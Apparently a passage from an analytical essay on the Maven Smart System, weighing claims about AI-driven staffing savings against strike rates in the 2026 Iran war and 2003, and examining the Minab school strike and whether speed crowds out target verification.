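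Since many of the 2003 records may be lost, a new experiment would be more practical. The Army could give two teams the same stream of images and reports, with decoys, bad weather, civilians and jammed signals mixed in. One team would use the Maven Smart System and the other the tools of 2003. The organisers could add people to the second team until it found as many real targets as the first, as quickly and with no more mistakes. The staffing ratio would be the size of the second team at that point divided by the size of the first.

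## Whether the Iran war of 2026 confirms the claim

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces using the Maven Smart System struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A CSIS explainer calls that total "a tenfold increase over what was possible" before the software. It also cites Probasco's staffing ratio as a measure of the system's gains, so a reader could easily take the war as proof of the ratio.

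The war offers some support for the claim. The Economist reports that the two allies probably flew more attack sorties that day than America did on the first day of serious fighting in 1991 or 2003 (about 1,300 each time), and with much smaller forces. It credits software that finds targets faster and more precisely, but says AI has played only a limited part so far. The strikes continued for weeks, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

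### Strikes and staff

None of these accounts gives the number of people who worked on Central Command's targets, so the number of targets hit can't show whether each person got more done. The Economist does describe the jobs involved. At the headquarters in Tampa, Florida, an intelligence directorate compiles a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of schools and hospitals. A "weaponeer" picks the munitions and lawyers review the targets. Planners then assemble a war plan, which the operations staff break down into daily orders. Several departments of a large headquarters share this work, so it is hard to see where a team of 20 would fit, although one retelling of the claim places the 20 in this war.

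The opening day is also a poor measure of a staff's speed, because much of the work came earlier. American officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. A staff of 100 that spends a year preparing 1,000 targets produces fewer than three a day in total, even if aircraft and missiles hit all 1,000 in one morning.

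Fixed targets from a list also differ from the fleeting ones in Probasco's comparison. American forces must have chased some fleeting targets in Iran too, such as mobile missile launchers, but the White House categories that Klare reports (more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones) don't separate them from the rest.

Manson, who has reported on the software more closely than most, said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". She added that the military was using Maven in combat on a larger scale than ever before, and that Central Command credited AI with cutting some tasks from days or hours to seconds. The software probably helped, but the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range and whether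 worthwhile targets remain. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) says that by July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted.

### The pace in 2003

CSIS gives no source for its tenfold figure. It may come from the official in Manson's book who described a rise from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000. A European general gave The Economist a lower baseline, saying that his side was moving from ten targets a day to 300.

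At first, the 2003 records make a limit of 100 a day look doubtful. *The Gulf War II Air Campaign, by the Numbers* (Dudney, 2003) counts 19,898 aim points that coalition forces struck in Iraq, or about 663 a day over 30 days, without Maven. In Iran, the 13,000 targets in 38 days average about 342 a day, and *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

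However, one target can have several aim points. A barracks with four buildings, for example, might be one target with four aim points. If the targets in Iran had about two aim points each, the two campaigns struck at nearly the same daily rate, and if they had more, the Iran campaign was faster. The totals also cover different forces, since the 2003 figure includes British and Australian strikes while the White House counted only American ones.

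A second difference favours Maven. About 78 percent of the aim points in 2003, or 15,592, were in support of ground forces. In many of those attacks, pilots searched an assigned area or took directions from troops on the ground, so headquarters may have done less of the work of finding targets. The other 4,306 aim points, which included air defences, government sites and suspected weapons of mass destruction, averaged about 144 a day. The Iran campaign had no comparable ground invasion, so staff presumably had to select most of the targets themselves. At two aim points per target, that campaign would have struck about 684 aim points a day, nearly five times as many.

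The gain in daily output could therefore be anywhere from zero to fivefold or more, depending on how one counts. Calculating the gain per person would require knowing the size of both staffs.

### The strike on the school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while early reports gave about 175. Critics of the software cite the strike as an example of what happens when the number of targets grows and checking doesn't keep up.

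The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis, according to which the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports that Central Command used coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a person familiar with the military's preliminary findings.

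The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst spotted changes at the site years before the strike, but the analyst's note went unread because the military's systems weren't connected. The New York Times (2026) adds that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on missiles, China and North Korea. That may help explain why nobody corrected the record.

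The role of AI is less clear. In March, officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and Semafor's sources agreed in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. But in May, Klare described a preliminary assessment in which the school had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, though Klare still called AI's role unclear. By late November, O'Connor was listing over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings among the reported causes.

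These accounts are compatible if the software copied an old error from a database onto a target list and people trusted the result. A clerk using a spreadsheet could have copied the same error. Journalists also disagree about the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model used in Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but the Times and Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* both say it doesn't directly produce targets.

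The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. UN-appointed investigators published theirs in September, concluding that the school building was the intended point of impact and that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. If the investigators are right about the point of impact, the missile worked properly and the mistake was in the choice of target.

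### Whether speed crowds out checking

Defense One argues that the strike shows that Maven moves the process faster than people can validate each step. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence on each target. A related worry is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation without testing it. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, who fears that approval could become "a mere formality".

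Minab does not clearly support the argument about speed. The wall had been up for at least nine years, so the military had ample time to correct the record before there was any hurry. A slower staff working from the same database could have made the same mistake, as the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy suggests. But the rush to add hundreds of locations before the war may have left less time to recheck old ones. It isn't known whether the school was among the additions.

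Other critics focus less on the software. Kevin Baker, in a Guardian essay that Defense One cites, says the drive to produce targets faster than an enemy can respond dates back to the Vietnam War and Cold War nuclear planning. A Lawfare article on the strike says the problem is a "deeply flawed decision-making process for target selection", whether or not AI is part of it. The laws of war require attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, regardless of the size of their targeting staff, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to do so.

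Defenders reply that people still make the decisions. According to The Economist, humans in the American forces approve each target except in extreme circumstances, such as air defence against many incoming missiles. But the value of that approval depends on the information behind it. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information and no older satellite photos to compare with current ones would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Specialists can make that comparison, but it is unclear whether anyone asked them to.

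The officer who said the software spots civilian objects better than a harried analyst may well be right, and The Economist judges that modern targeting systems are far better at limiting civilian deaths per strike. But total civilian deaths can still rise if the number of strikes grows. If the software halves the risk of a mistaken strike but commanders order ten times as many strikes, they should expect five times as many mistakes.

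The software could also help with the checking. The Economist describes how Maven can match a Telegram post about a passing missile launcher with satellite data on Iranian military radios. The Minab school had a website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times. A program that can link a post to a launcher could presumably link a school's website to an entry on a target list. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely get such features because they rarely ask for them.

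An official told The Economist that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the number of Pentagon staff working on civilian protection by 90 percent. Central Command's team was at a third of its earlier size, with the heaviest losses among staff who worked on planning and in "strike cells". Such staff can help planners notice when a change on the ground has made a target out of date. The official said that the more they did in planning, the less they had to worry about incidents like the one in Minab.

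Those staff cuts were a political decision. The Economist groups them with Hegseth's firing of military lawyers and his loosening of the rules of engagement, and does not suggest that Maven made the staff unnecessary. It would be wrong to blame the software for the loss of those staff or to count them as labour it saved.

### Gathering data and verifying it

Much of this dispute depends on which jobs the software replaces. Some people in a targeting organisation gather data by searching images, copying coordinates between systems and telephoning other offices. Others verify it by asking whether the building is still a barracks and who is inside. A headquarters could hand most of the gathering to software and keep all its verifiers, or even move some of the gatherers into verification. Probasco doesn't say which jobs disappeared, so we can't tell from the staffing ratio whether the corps did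 either.

If Cukor is right that analysis took only 3 percent of the time, software could remove most of the labour without changing verification. A hundredfold saving would also require faster analysis or less of it, unless many of the 2,000 never worked on targeting.

The changes probably went beyond gathering. Manson told Hendrix that computers were taking over three of the six steps that had needed a person, and that the human was becoming a supervisor at a fourth.

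Verification is also hard to finish, because targets change after someone has checked them. The Economist reports that Israeli forces in Gaza struck buildings that Hamas had left and families had since moved into. The army rechecked its targets, but not often enough. If a database holds 10,000 targets and a proper check takes an hour, 20 people working ten-hour days would need 50 days to check them all once, by which time the first checks would be seven weeks old. Software could shorten this by flagging sites that had changed, but it also adds targets to the database.

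In Minab, an analyst had done the verification, but the result never reached the people who chose the target. Better connections between databases, which Maven is meant to provide, might have saved the school, and so might one more person comparing an old photograph with a new one. Manson told Hendrix that the military would have to disclose how long it takes over each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target before anyone could judge whether the software leaves enough time for such checks.
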